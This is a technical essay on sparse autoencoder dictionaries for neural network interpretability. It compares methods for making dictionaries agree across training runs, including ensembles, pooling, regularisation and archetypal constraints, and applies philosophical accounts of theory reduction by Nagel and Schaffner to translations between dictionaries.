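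*C²R* (2026) objects that OrtSAE's penalty treats all latents alike and could destroy rare ones early in training. Its own penalty also uses decoder cosine to find redundant latents, but scales with how strongly they activate, which adds some information that decoder directions lack.

Korznikov and colleagues also decompose BatchTopK latents directly into OrtSAE latents. A BatchTopK latent that fires only on "Queen" becomes an OrtSAE latent for "Queen" plus another for titles and royalty. They selected cases where the sum of the OrtSAE latents has a cosine above 0.95 with the original direction, a much closer fit than the average in the GPT-2 meta-dictionary. The original latent had absorbed the general concept of royalty, since "Queen" still has its own latent in the translation.

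## What is gained and lost by combining several dictionaries?

Matching, stitching and meta-dictionaries all relate one dictionary to another. Researchers can also use several dictionaries at once, merge them into one, or change the training so that separate runs agree. Using several at once improves reconstruction but does not resolve the disagreements between them.

### Bagging and boosting

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) adapts two common supervised learning methods, bagging and boosting. Bagging trains several SAEs that differ only in seed and averages their reconstructions. Boosting trains SAEs one after another. The first reconstructs the activation, each later one reconstructs what the earlier ones missed, and the final reconstruction is the sum of their outputs.

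Each reconstruction is a constant plus a sum of scaled directions, so the average of $J$ reconstructions has the same form:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat{x}^{(j)} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} b^{(j)} + \sum_{j}\sum_{i}\frac{z^{(j)}_i}{J}\, d^{(j)}_i$$

Averaging the outputs of $J$ SAEs gives the same result as one long dictionary that contains every latent of every SAE, with each strength divided by $J$. Boosting also gives a long dictionary, but without the division. But a latent in a later boosted SAE responds to what the earlier SAEs failed to reconstruct, so computing its strength requires their reconstructions as well as the activation.

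Concatenating two dictionaries keeps the latents of both but doesn't translate between them. Suppose we concatenate the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries of coloured shapes and average their reconstructions. A blue square then activates "blue" and "square" at strength 0.5 each and "blue square" at 0.71. The reconstruction is still perfect, but L0 rises to 3. Editing also becomes harder, because switching off "blue" removes only half of the colour. The rest comes from "blue square".

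Real dictionaries of equal width overlap more than these two. If 75% of latents have a counterpart in another run, as on GPT-2, a second dictionary of 16,384 latents adds only about 4,100 distinct ones, so the pair has 32,768 entries but about 20,500 distinct latents. Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries overlap less. About 35% of the latents in one of them were missing from all eight other runs, so a ninth dictionary of 32,768 latents would still add roughly 11,500 distinct ones.

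### What ensembles gain in reconstruction

Gadgil and colleagues split the expected reconstruction error into two parts. The bias $B$ is the error that would remain after averaging over infinitely many seeds. The variance $V$ is the average squared distance between one SAE's reconstruction and that infinite average. With $J$ independent seeds the expected error is

$$B + \frac{V}{J},$$

so bagging can remove only the variance. Boosting targets the bias, because each SAE trains on the remaining error.

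They tested ensembles of eight SAEs on three language models, using ReLU SAEs for GELU-1L (a one-layer model), TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M and JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE has about 16,000 latents and was trained on 800 million tokens. As a baseline, they trained a single SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble. To measure stability, they found each latent's highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in four other runs, then averaged these values over all latents.

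| | Explained variance: GELU-1L | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B | Stability: GELU-1L | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.920 | 0.705 | 0.677 | 0.581 |
| One SAE, eight times as wide | 0.946 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 0.372 | 0.204 | 0.268 |
| Bagging | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.974 | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.633 |
| Boosting | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.583 |

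The squared errors behind this table let us estimate how much of the error depends on the seed. On Pythia, bagging eight SAEs reduced the error from 33.0 to 24.7. Solving $B + V = 33.0$ and $B + V/8 = 24.7$ gives a variance $V$ of about 9.4, or 29% of a single SAE's error. The same calculation gives 18% for GELU-1L and 77% for Gemma. It is unclear why Gemma differs so much.

Bagging's gains in stability are less meaningful than they look, because they can only come from giving each latent more candidates to match. Bagging doesn't change how any SAE trains, so an ensemble contains the same kind of latents as a single SAE. But each latent in a single SAE is matched to its closest counterpart in four other SAEs, while each latent in an ensemble is matched to its closest counterpart in four other ensembles, which contain 32 SAEs in total.

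The wide baseline is also weak on this measure. On Pythia, the wide SAE scored only 0.204, while a random direction's best cosine with four dictionaries of 129,000 random latents would be about 0.17. Many of the wide SAE's latents were probably dead. This weakness doesn't affect the reconstruction scores, where boosting beat the wide SAE on all three models, but training the wide SAE better might close much of the gap in stability.

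### What ensembles lose

The main loss is sparsity. Each Pythia SAE has 128 active latents, so eight of them have 1,024. The activation has only 768 numbers, so the code is no longer a short description of it. Any 768 linearly independent directions can reproduce such an activation exactly, so boosting's explained variance of 0.998 is less impressive than it sounds.

Gadgil and colleagues gave the wide SAE about the same L0 as the boosted ensemble, so that comparison is reasonably fair. They couldn't match the wide SAE's L0 to that of the bagged ensemble, which had more active latents than a wide SAE had even with a very small sparsity penalty. Despite this advantage, bagging explained less variance than the wide SAE on two of the three models.

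They argue that a high total L0 does not make the latents harder to interpret. Descriptions written by a language model predicted the activity of ensemble latents about as well as that of a single SAE's latents (for example, 0.857 for bagging and 0.840 for one SAE on Pythia 160M). This test looks at latents one at a time, so it doesn't measure the extra work of reading 1,024 active latents or of noticing that several are near copies.

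The effect of the copies is clearer when a task uses several latents. Gadgil and colleagues picked the latents most associated with a concept and trained a classifier on them. With a single latent, bagging on Pythia 70M did slightly better than one SAE on all four datasets, though the differences were mostly within the margin of error. With five latents, it did worse on all four. Its accuracy at recognising programming languages, for example, was 0.728, compared with 0.805 for one SAE. This is probably because the five best latents in a bagged ensemble include several versions of the same one. Boosting scored 0.795 on the programming language dataset, slightly below one SAE, but did better than one SAE on the other three.

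Removing a concept is even harder with bagging. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting a few latents damages a classifier for one concept without damaging classifiers for others. Bagging lowered this score from 0.264 to 0.016 on Pythia 160M and from 0.096 to 0.016 on Gemma. Boosting scored 0.270 and 0.117. If eight bagged dictionaries each have a latent for the concept, each latent contributes only an eighth of its usual strength, so deleting a few leaves most of the concept in place.

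In a related test, Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to predict professions from biographies in which, for example, all professors were men and all nurses were women. They deleted 20 latents associated with gender and measured how much of the gap to an unbiased classifier this closed. On Pythia 70M, bagging did worse than one SAE on three of four pairs of professions and no better on the fourth. On Pythia 160M, it did better on all four. Redundancy therefore doesn't always outweigh the benefit of having more latents to choose from.

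Boosting avoids most of the copying because relearning what an earlier SAE already reconstructs does little to reduce a later SAE's error. Its latents can also differ in how specific they are. On Pythia 160M, one latent from the first SAE responds to programming terms in general, while one from the last responds to particular terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". But boosting takes the longest to train. On one GPU, a boosted ensemble for Gemma took over five days, compared with almost four days for bagging, two and a half days for the wide SAE and 11 hours for a single SAE. Bagged SAEs can also train in parallel.

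### Pooling the latents that reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues also start from several runs but build a dictionary of ordinary size. They go through the latents of all the runs in order and add each one to a pool unless its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with that of a latent already in the pool. They estimate how often each pooled latent reappears across the runs, keep the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and train the resulting SAE for about 2 million more tokens, compared with 1 billion for an ordinary run.

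The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a standard TopK dictionary (0.892 in the main set-up) and had far fewer unstable latents. A modest number of source runs was enough. An SAE that started from the latents least likely to reappear gave worse reconstruction than a randomly initialised SAE trained for the same short time.

The table compares the pooled dictionary with a standard one on SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. Higher is better in every row.

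| Test | Standard | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious signal | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Pooling slightly helped the tests that use latents one by one and slightly hurt those that remove a group of them. This drop is much smaller than the one from bagging, and the dictionary stays as sparse as before. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that stability and reconstruction need not trade off in this construction, but add that this doesn't show a single training run could achieve both. When they changed the single-run training loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, the latents became more stable but explained variance fell substantially.

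Removing near duplicates is a crude form of translation. Each discarded latent has a representative in the pool, but a cosine of 0.7 is too low to make the two interchangeable, as Li's ablation test showed. The pool also depends on the order of processing. For example, if three latents lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, neighbours have a cosine of 0.77 and the outer two have 0.17. The pool keeps the latents at 0 and 80 degrees if the one at 0 comes first, but only the latent at 40 degrees if that one comes first.

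Selecting latents that reappear across the source runs removes those the runs disagree about, so the low share of unstable latents is partly a result of the selection rule. The reconstruction score is more informative because the selection rule did not guarantee it. A stricter test of stability would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and match their latents.

The further training made some latents less stable again. In the run that Gerasimov and colleagues show, every selected latent had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 beforehand, and some fell below that afterwards. They take this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction. It fits the idea that the consensus leaves gaps, which the loss pushes some latents to fill in a way specific to that run. Some latents may also have fallen below the 0.7 threshold because they were already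 close to it.

### Training several dictionaries to agree

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, build agreement into the loss. Their method, Mutual Feature Regularization, trains $N$ TopK SAEs in parallel and adds the penalty

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{MMCS}(W_i, W_j)\bigr),$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights of SAE $i$ and MMCS is the mean best cosine introduced earlier. The penalty is zero when the SAEs have learned the same directions, whatever those directions are. The method also restarts an SAE from new random weights if too many of its latents stay inactive early in training.

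The motivation comes from synthetic data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. Marks and colleagues trained two ordinary SAEs and compared each latent's similarity to its partner in the other SAE with its similarity to the nearest true feature. The correlation was 0.625, so agreement between the SAEs was a useful but imperfect guide to whether a latent matched a true feature. In some runs, about 15 rarely active latents in each SAE closely matched latents in the other but resembled no true feature. Restarting SAEs that had too many inactive latents consistently prevented large clusters of these false matches and raised the correlation to 0.668. Adding the penalty changed the final reconstruction error by 2.4% relative to restarting alone.

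Five SAEs were trained together on the output of GPT-2's first MLP, with $k$ from 6 to 30. Reconstruction error fell by 17.5% at $k = 6$ (the paper's figure of 21% divides by the new error instead of the old one) but rose by about 9% at $k = 30$. GPT-2's prediction loss with an SAE's output in place of the MLP's fell at every $k$, by between 3.5% and 8.6%. However, the SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens and reconstructed poorly, so this loss was still above 9, compared with 3.12 for the unmodified model. It is not yet known whether the penalty helps well-trained dictionaries.

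### Archetypal SAEs and the shared starting point

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that retraining a TopK SAE on the vision model DINOv2 with a new seed gave a one-to-one matching score of only about 0.5. Their archetypal SAE requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of data activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A relaxed version allows small deviations from this average. They report much higher stability, with the relaxed version reconstructing as well as standard SAEs.

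The restriction also limits which concepts a dictionary can represent. In the coloured-shapes example, every activation contains one unit of shape, and so does every weighted average of activations. The strict version therefore can't learn a pure "blue" direction. The closest direction it can learn is the average of the blue circle, blue square and blue triangle, which has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with "blue".

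Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the reported stability comes mainly from the starting point. The method clusters the activations and uses the cluster centres as the initial decoder directions. These centres are the same for every run, so all runs start with identical decoders, although their encoder weights and data order differ. A similar concern applies to Gemma Scope, whose SAEs share a random seed.

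One study distinguishes stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where two runs start apart and converge. It measured stabilisation in SAEs of 4,096 latents trained on Pythia 160M, using the mean distance (one minus the cosine) from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run. Ordinary TopK SAEs began far apart and reached a distance of about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. Archetypal SAEs with random starting weights also converged, but more slowly, going from about 0.88 to 0.35.

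They then separated the effect of the restriction from that of the starting point. The table shows the average distance under one-to-one matching (lower means more agreement) and $R^2$, which measures reconstruction quality.

| | DINOv2: distance | $R^2$ | Pythia 160M: distance | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
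| Archetypal without the restriction, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The last two rows are identical because removing the restriction turns the archetypal SAE into an ordinary one with the same starting directions. Sharing the starting directions alone gives more agreement than the full archetypal method, and the restriction makes reconstruction much worse on Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

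Brzozowski and Chung also raise a problem with the cosine itself. If all activations share a large common component, so do the cluster centres, and unrelated centres look similar. The average cosine between unrelated centres was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

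The evidence against the archetypal method strongly supports the claim about starting points, because the ablation isolates their effect directly. But it covers only one image class (rabbits) and one layer of one language model, and it uses the reference settings without a search for better ones. The restriction might help stability elsewhere.

### Ordered latents and aligned encoders

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang et al., December 2025) introduces a method that puts an SAE's latents in a fixed order. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the method requires ever longer prefixes of the list to reconstruct the activation, which makes the dictionaries more consistent. Fixing the order can't by itself improve a matching score that ignores order, so any gain in such a score must come from the prefixes changing which latents the SAE learns.

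For example, suppose activations lie in a plane and vary more along one axis than the other. Ignoring the limit on negative strengths, any two perpendicular directions in the plane reconstruct the activations perfectly, so two runs could choose different pairs. If the first direction must also reconstruct as much as possible alone, it has to be the axis of greatest variation, and every run should find it. The network may still use another pair of directions for its own computations. If the activations are spread evenly around a circle, every direction does equally well alone, so this requirement doesn't determine which one a run finds.

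*Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, instead constrains each encoder row $w$ and decoder direction $d$ to have a dot product of exactly 1. If an activation is $z d$ and the constants are zero, the encoder row then gives the correct strength, $w \cdot z d = z$. They report that this improved reconstruction and stability across seeds while also reducing the number of dead latents. The constraint passes no information between runs, so two runs with different starting weights can still learn different dictionaries.

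### Is enforced agreement evidence about the network?

Agreement between runs is evidence that a latent reflects the network only if runs would agree less often on an artefact. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{artefact} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{artefact})} \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{artefact})}.$$

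Suppose that independent runs share 90% of the latents that reflect the network and 10% of the artefacts. A match then multiplies the odds that a latent reflects the network by 9. If both runs start from the same directions and barely move, they share nearly all latents of either kind, so this factor is close to 1 and a match provides almost no evidence. A penalty on disagreement between runs also pushes the factor towards 1, because it rewards shared artefacts as much as shared features.

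The restrictions that pass nothing between runs are harder to judge. The agreement a restriction produces is informative if the restriction describes how the network represents things, but otherwise all the runs may agree on the same wrong dictionary. Poor reconstruction is a warning sign, as with archetypal SAEs on Pythia, but good reconstruction can't rule the problem out, since the nine colour-shape pairs also reconstruct every object perfectly.

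Stabilisation is better evidence than a shared start, but runs can also converge because of the SAE's design or the statistics of the data. Training on a copy of the network with random weights is a useful control, as it was for Gerasimov and colleagues' stable latents. If a method that enforces agreement produces as much agreement on the random copy, the agreement isn't due to anything the network has learned. For penalties such as Mutual Feature Regularization, one could also train new SAEs separately without the penalty and count how many of the agreed latents they find.

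## When would a translation between dictionaries count as a reduction?

Two dictionaries of one layer usually differ in many latents unless something forces them to match. One may still reduce to the other, meaning that every claim made with the reduced dictionary follows from the other one. Philosophers of science have worked out conditions for reductions between theories. They had physics and biology in mind, so applying their conditions to dictionaries is an extrapolation.

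In the oldest modern account, reduction is simply translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudolf Carnap held in 1928 that a concept reduces to others if we can transform every statement about it into statements about them. Later accounts also address what justifies the translation.

### Nagel's two conditions

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), defined reduction as explaining one theory's laws by means of another theory. The difficult cases are those where the reduced theory uses a term that the reducing theory lacks. For these he set two formal conditions:

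- **Connectability.** Additional assumptions must link the missing term to terms of the reducing theory. Later writers call these assumptions bridge laws.
- **Derivability.** With the help of these assumptions, the laws of the reduced theory must follow logically from the reducing theory.

His main example is the law that, for a fixed amount of an ideal gas, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. Mechanics, together with some assumptions about molecules, implies that pressure times volume is proportional to the molecules' mean kinetic energy. But "temperature" is not a term of mechanics, so the gas law doesn't follow until we add the postulate that temperature is proportional to mean kinetic energy.

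Nagel considered that a link might hold because of what the words mean, as a convention, or as a factual hypothesis. The temperature postulate isn't true by meaning, since people can understand and measure temperature without knowing about molecules. Whether it is a convention or a hypothesis depends on how one sets out the theory. If it is the only link between molecules and experiment, physicists can't test it, so it works as a convention. If other links tie the theory to viscosity or heat flow, physicists can test it as a hypothesis by calculating the kinetic energy from those measurements and checking it against the temperature.

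Nagel also thought the formal conditions were too easy to meet, because one could choose premises just to make the derivation work, so he required independent evidence for them. The reduction of heat to mechanics was valuable because it connected gas laws that had seemed unrelated and led physicists to new ones.

### Approximate reductions

Scientific theories rarely follow exactly from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the example of Galileo's law that bodies near the ground fall with constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the acceleration depends on the distance from the Earth's centre and is about 0.03% smaller one kilometre above the ground, so the theory strictly contradicts Galileo's law and implies only an approximation of it.

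In 1967, Kenneth Schaffner proposed that reducing a theory requires deriving a corrected version of it. The corrected version should predict more accurately than the original, closely resemble it, and help explain why it worked as well as it did. Schaffner also required the links between the two theories' terms to be one-to-one.

Winther (2009), in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*, argues that when two theories are conceptually far apart, the demand for one-to-one links conflicts with the demand for resemblance to the original theory. If we correct the reduced theory enough to get one-to-one links, it no longer resembles the original.

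Physicists often use "reduction" differently from philosophers, as Thomas Nickles pointed out in a paper that an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses. For physicists, one theory reduces to another if it turns into the other in some limit. Special relativity, for example, reduces to Newtonian mechanics when speeds are small compared with the speed of light. Philosophers say instead that Newtonian mechanics reduces to relativity.

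### What a dictionary commits its users to

A dictionary is a set of vectors and thresholds, not a theory. But a researcher who uses it to describe a network makes claims of three kinds:

- **Units.** The network builds its activations from these directions.
- **Activity.** On a given activation, these latents are active, with these strengths.
- **Removal.** Removing latent $i$ changes the activation by $-z_i d_i$ and has a particular effect on the network's output.

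The later layers of the network are the same whichever dictionary we use, so a translation that preserves a latent's direction and strength also preserves the effect of removing it. Reduction would require deriving claims about the direction, strength and removal effect of one dictionary's latents from the other dictionary and a bridge between the two.

There is a way to derive the activity claims that almost always works. Let $D_A$ be dictionary A's decoder and $E_B$ dictionary B's encoder. We can decode A's code and encode the result with B:

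$$z_B = E_B(D_A(z_A))$$

If A reconstructs every activation perfectly, applying B's encoder to A's reconstructions gives B's code exactly. By this standard, B's activity claims follow from those of any dictionary with perfect reconstruction, however little the two have in common. But the rule uses B's own encoder, with one row for every latent of B, so it already contains most of what it is supposed to derive. Nagel's requirement of independent evidence rules this out. An informative bridge between dictionaries needs to be much simpler than B, for example by linking each latent to a few others, and to hold on data not used to choose it.

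### One object: a sum or an "and"

The coloured shapes show how much the direction of a reduction matters. A blue square activates "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each in the six-latent dictionary, and "blue square" at strength √2 in the nine-latent one.

To get the strength of "blue" from the nine-latent code, we add up the three blue combinations:

$$z_{\text{blue}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(z_{\text{blue circle}} + z_{\text{blue square}} + z_{\text{blue triangle}}\right)$$

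No such sum works in the other direction. Suppose some weighted sum of the six strengths, plus a constant, gave the strength of "blue square" on every object. Any such sum gives the same total for a blue square and a red circle as for a blue circle and a red square, because both pairs of objects use the same four properties. But the totals should be √2 and 0. We need a rule that checks for both properties at once, such as

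$$z_{\text{blue square}} = \sqrt{2}\,\min(z_{\text{blue}}, z_{\text{square}}),$$

which is an "and" rule.

The reverse is true of the directions. "Blue square" points along the sum of "blue" and "square", but no weighted sum of the nine directions gives "blue" alone, as the first section showed. The table shows what we can derive when each activation contains one object.

| Claims | Nine-latent dictionary, derived from the six | Six-latent dictionary, derived from the nine |
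|---|---|---|
| Units | Yes, each direction is a sum of two | No |
| Activity | Yes, with an "and" rule | Yes, with a sum |
| Removal | Yes, by removing a colour and a shape together | No, since removing "blue" would leave a colourless shape |

For single objects, the nine-latent dictionary reduces to the six-latent one, but not the reverse. The reduction still fails Schaffner's test because its links aren't one-to-one.

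Critics of Schaffner's model raised the same problem about genetics. Winther distinguishes two versions of it. In one, a single term of the reduced theory corresponds to several terms of the reducing theory. In the other, one term of the reducing theory corresponds to different terms of the reduced theory in different contexts. Philosophers call the first version multiple realisation, and Jerry Fodor used it to argue against reduction in 1974. The standard example is pain, which may occur in both human and octopus brains, so no single type of brain state corresponds to it.

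Both occur with the coloured shapes. If we try to reduce the six-latent dictionary to the nine-latent one, "blue" corresponds to three latents. If we reduce the nine to the six, "square" is part of "blue square", "red square" or "green square", depending on which colour is active. The "and" rule handles that dependence on context.

Multiple realisation also occurs in real dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues, as cited by Leask and colleagues, found that narrow dictionaries had latents for mathematical text in general, while wider ones had latents for particular kinds of mathematics. We can link the general latent to a list of specific ones, but the list may change with each width and seed.

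Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend Nagel's account. They argue that the supposed difficulties either disappear on closer inspection or are substantive questions that don't refute it. They don't think multiple realisation is an obstacle, and the coloured shapes example supports them here. A link to three latents is as exact as a link to one, and the sum uses the same weight for each. The six don't reduce to the nine because the nine directions cannot produce "blue".

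*Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction* (Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, 2011) suggests another response, dividing the multiply realised property into narrower types that match the physical ones. Here that would mean dividing "blue" into blue in circles, blue in squares and blue in triangles. This restores one-to-one links between activities, but only by turning the six-latent dictionary's colours into the combinations we were trying to reduce them to.

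### Two objects at once

Now suppose that an activation can represent two objects by adding their vectors. A scene with a blue square and a red circle has the activation

$$\text{blue} + \text{square} + \text{red} + \text{circle}.$$

A scene with a blue circle and a red square has exactly the same activation. This is the same linear dependence that breaks the uniqueness theorem for the nine directions.

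The six-latent dictionary gives both scenes the same code, with four latents at strength 1. This code is correct for both because it represents which colours and shapes are present but not how they are paired. The nine-latent dictionary can reconstruct the activation perfectly with "blue square" and "red circle", with "blue circle" and "red square", or with all four latents at half strength. Its encoder receives only the activation, which is the same for both scenes, so it has to give them the same code. If that code is "blue square" and "red circle", it is correct for one scene and wrong for the other. Reading the code as a description of the scene therefore adds a claim about pairing that the activation doesn't support.

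The "and" rule fails here too. It switches on all four combinations, each at √2, when applied to the six-latent code. Their sum is twice the activation, so the squared error is the same as for a reconstruction of zero.

The nine-latent dictionary therefore reduces to the six-latent one only if we also assume that each activation contains a single object. Such assumptions are not unusual in reductions. In the version of Schaffner's model that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues defend, we first restrict the reducing theory with assumptions of this kind and then apply the bridge laws.

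The assumption also gives us a limit in the physicists' sense, because the translation becomes exact as the share $p$ of activations containing two objects goes to zero. Suppose each object is drawn at random from the nine, and all other activations contain one object. The "and" rule fails only when two objects differ in both colour and shape, which happens for 4/9 of the pairs, so it fails on a share $4p/9$ of all activations. If 9% of activations contain two objects, it fails on 4% of them all.

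Comparing the network's activations for the two scenes would show whether they encode the pairing. The network might add something to the activation when blue and square belong to one object, such as an extra direction for blue squares. The two scenes would then have different activations, and a dictionary of six properties would not capture the difference. If the activations are identical, later layers can't recover the pairing from them, and any record of it would have to be elsewhere, for example on another token.

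The same ambiguity could affect the latents of a language model. If the parts "scientist" and "German" are both active, the text might be about a German scientist, or might mention a scientist and, separately, a German.

### When are two dictionaries equivalent?

In a reduction, one theory is usually more fundamental than the other. Two theories can also be the same theory in different notation, which philosophers call theoretical equivalence. Clark Glymour argued in 1970 that equivalent theories must translate into each other as well as make the same predictions. On the strict reading, translating a claim into the other theory and back must return the original claim.

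This round trip is a useful test for dictionaries. For single objects, codes from both the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries come back unchanged. A blue square's code becomes "blue" and "square", and the "and" rule turns these back into "blue square" at √2. For two objects that differ in both colour and shape, two combinations go in and four come back.

The circle from the earlier discussion of curved concepts fails in a different way. Each of dictionary A's directions (at 0, 120 and 240 degrees) is the sum of its two neighbours in dictionary B (at 60, 180 and 300 degrees), and vice versa. A represents the point at 0 degrees with one latent at strength 1. Translating this into B gives B's latents at 300 and 60 degrees, and translating those back gives A's latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees with strengths 2, 1 and 1. These still add up to the right point, because A's three directions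 cancel out at equal strength, but the code now has three active latents instead of one. Each dictionary's directions therefore translate into the other's, but the translation doesn't preserve claims about which latents are active.

### Does a latent mean the same in both dictionaries?

Paul Feyerabend objected to Nagel's connectability condition because he thought the meaning of a scientific term depends on the theory around it. If so, a term in the old theory and its supposed counterpart in the new one don't mean the same thing, and linking them is a mistake. According to Winther, Feyerabend saw supposed reductions as replacements of one theory by another.

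Something similar can happen with dictionaries. Suppose a dictionary has the six property latents and also a "blue square" latent. Its encoder may use "blue square" alone for blue squares, to keep one fewer latent active, so that "blue" fires only on blue circles and blue triangles. This "blue" latent has a decoder cosine of 1 with the "blue" latent in the six-latent dictionary, but it means "blue and not square". If all nine objects are equally common, Li's layer error for the pair is 1/3, above the 0.25 limit for nearly equal contributions. A language model might well describe both latents as "blue things", so comparing their descriptions could miss the difference.

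Feyerabend's objection is less damaging here than in physics, though. He thought that theory affects even the terms scientists use to report observations, which would leave no neutral ground for comparing two theories. Two dictionaries do have neutral ground, because both encode the same activations, which don't depend on either SAE. We can run both on the same inputs and see that one "blue" latent misses a third of the cases.

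We can then correct the translation in Schaffner's spirit, by adding the missing cases back in:

$$z_{\text{blue}}^{*} = z_{\text{blue}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,z_{\text{blue square}}$$

This corrected strength equals 1 on all three blue objects, as in the six-latent dictionary. In this example, the difference in meaning requires a better bridge, but the two dictionaries can still be compared.

### Classifying the bridges

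Each method from the earlier sections supplies a different kind of bridge. The table classifies them by the claims they let us derive.

| Bridge | What it links | Units | Activity | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | Each latent to one other | Exactly | Exactly | Exactly |
| One-to-one matches | Some latents to one other | Approximately | For some pairs | For some pairs |
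| Swapped groups | Groups of latents | Not for single latents | Not for single latents | Not for single latents |
| Meta-dictionaries | Each latent to a few meta-latents | Approximately | Untested | Untested |
| Shared subspaces | Regions of activation space | Not for single latents | Only as a sum | Only for whole groups |
| Ensembles | Nothing | By copying | By copying | By copying |

**Reordering and rescaling** features meets every condition, including the round trip. Two dictionaries that differ only in the order and scale of their features are equivalent, so neither reduces the other in any interesting sense. In a TopK dictionary, however, rescaling can change which features are selected.

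One-to-one matches are the kind of link Schaffner's model requires, but they usually cover only part of a dictionary. Connectability requires a link for every term, and orphan latents have none, so the dictionary as a whole doesn't reduce. For the matched latents, reduction depends on what kind of link a match is. If we define a match as a cosine of at least 0.7, the pairing is a convention in Nagel's sense, and no further measurement can refute it. The claim that matched latents have the same effect is a factual hypothesis, which Li's removal test supported for between 12% and 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. For those pairs, a finding about one latent carries over approximately to the other.

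**Swapped groups** come close to a weaker model of reduction that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1956. In their model, the reducing theory must explain every observation that the reduced theory explains, and do so more systematically, but no terms need to be linked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a model also covers theories that scientists have discarded, such as the phlogiston theory of combustion. If activations count as the observations, replacing a group of latents with another that has a lower error meets the first requirement, at least on average. But it gives no rule for translating any single latent. In the coloured shapes, all fifteen latents belong to one group, so the swap shows only that nine latents can replace the other six.

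**Meta-dictionaries** link the directions and leave activity untested. They also imply a rule for activity. If latent $i$ has strength $z_i$ and its direction contains meta-latent $m$ with weight $a_{im}$, then, ignoring the constant vector, the activation contains that meta-latent with strength

$$z_m = \sum_i a_{im}\, z_i.$$

For the coloured shapes, this rule is the sum that gave us "blue" from its three combinations. We could check the rule by running the wide and narrow dictionaries on the same text, as suggested earlier for the Einstein latent. If the rule held, that would be independent evidence for the bridge.

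Meta-dictionaries also illustrate Winther's conflict. If we replaced each direction in the wide dictionary with its reconstruction from meta-latents, the corrected directions would follow exactly from the meta-dictionary. But on GPT-2 a typical corrected direction would have a cosine of only about 0.74 with the original, so it is doubtful whether the corrected dictionary would still be close enough to the one we wanted to reduce. Using more active meta-latents would bring the corrected directions closer to the originals, but it would also make each latent's translation longer and less informative.

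Shared subspaces let us translate only the summed contribution of a group of latents, so they don't reduce one dictionary to the other. Gerasimov and colleagues think that differences between seeds often reflect "basis ambiguity", meaning that each run picks different directions for the same region. If they are right, then in those cases no fact about the network would make one run's unstable latents correct, and we would lose nothing by failing to derive them from another run's.

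We can derive each dictionary's claims from an ensemble only because the ensemble contains that dictionary. Nagel discusses a similar move, in which we rewrite a law of the reduced theory in the reducing theory's terms and add it as a new postulate. The law then follows, but he notes that the postulate may add almost nothing to what the theory explains. A concatenated dictionary has the same weakness, and pooling does only slightly better.

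The results on width support only a partial reduction. Even if many latents of a wide dictionary are roughly combinations of latents from a narrower one, its novel latents may not be. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic by Adly Templeton, which found latents for particular chemical elements in a wide dictionary that a smaller one did not represent. Such latents can be reduced to the narrow dictionary only if they can be expressed as combinations of its latents.

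It is also unclear which dictionary should count as more fundamental. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers call one theory more fundamental than another because it accounts for more observations, is simpler or better organised, or is closer to the truth about what exists. A wide dictionary usually reconstructs activations better and a narrow one has fewer units, but neither advantage shows which directions the network uses.

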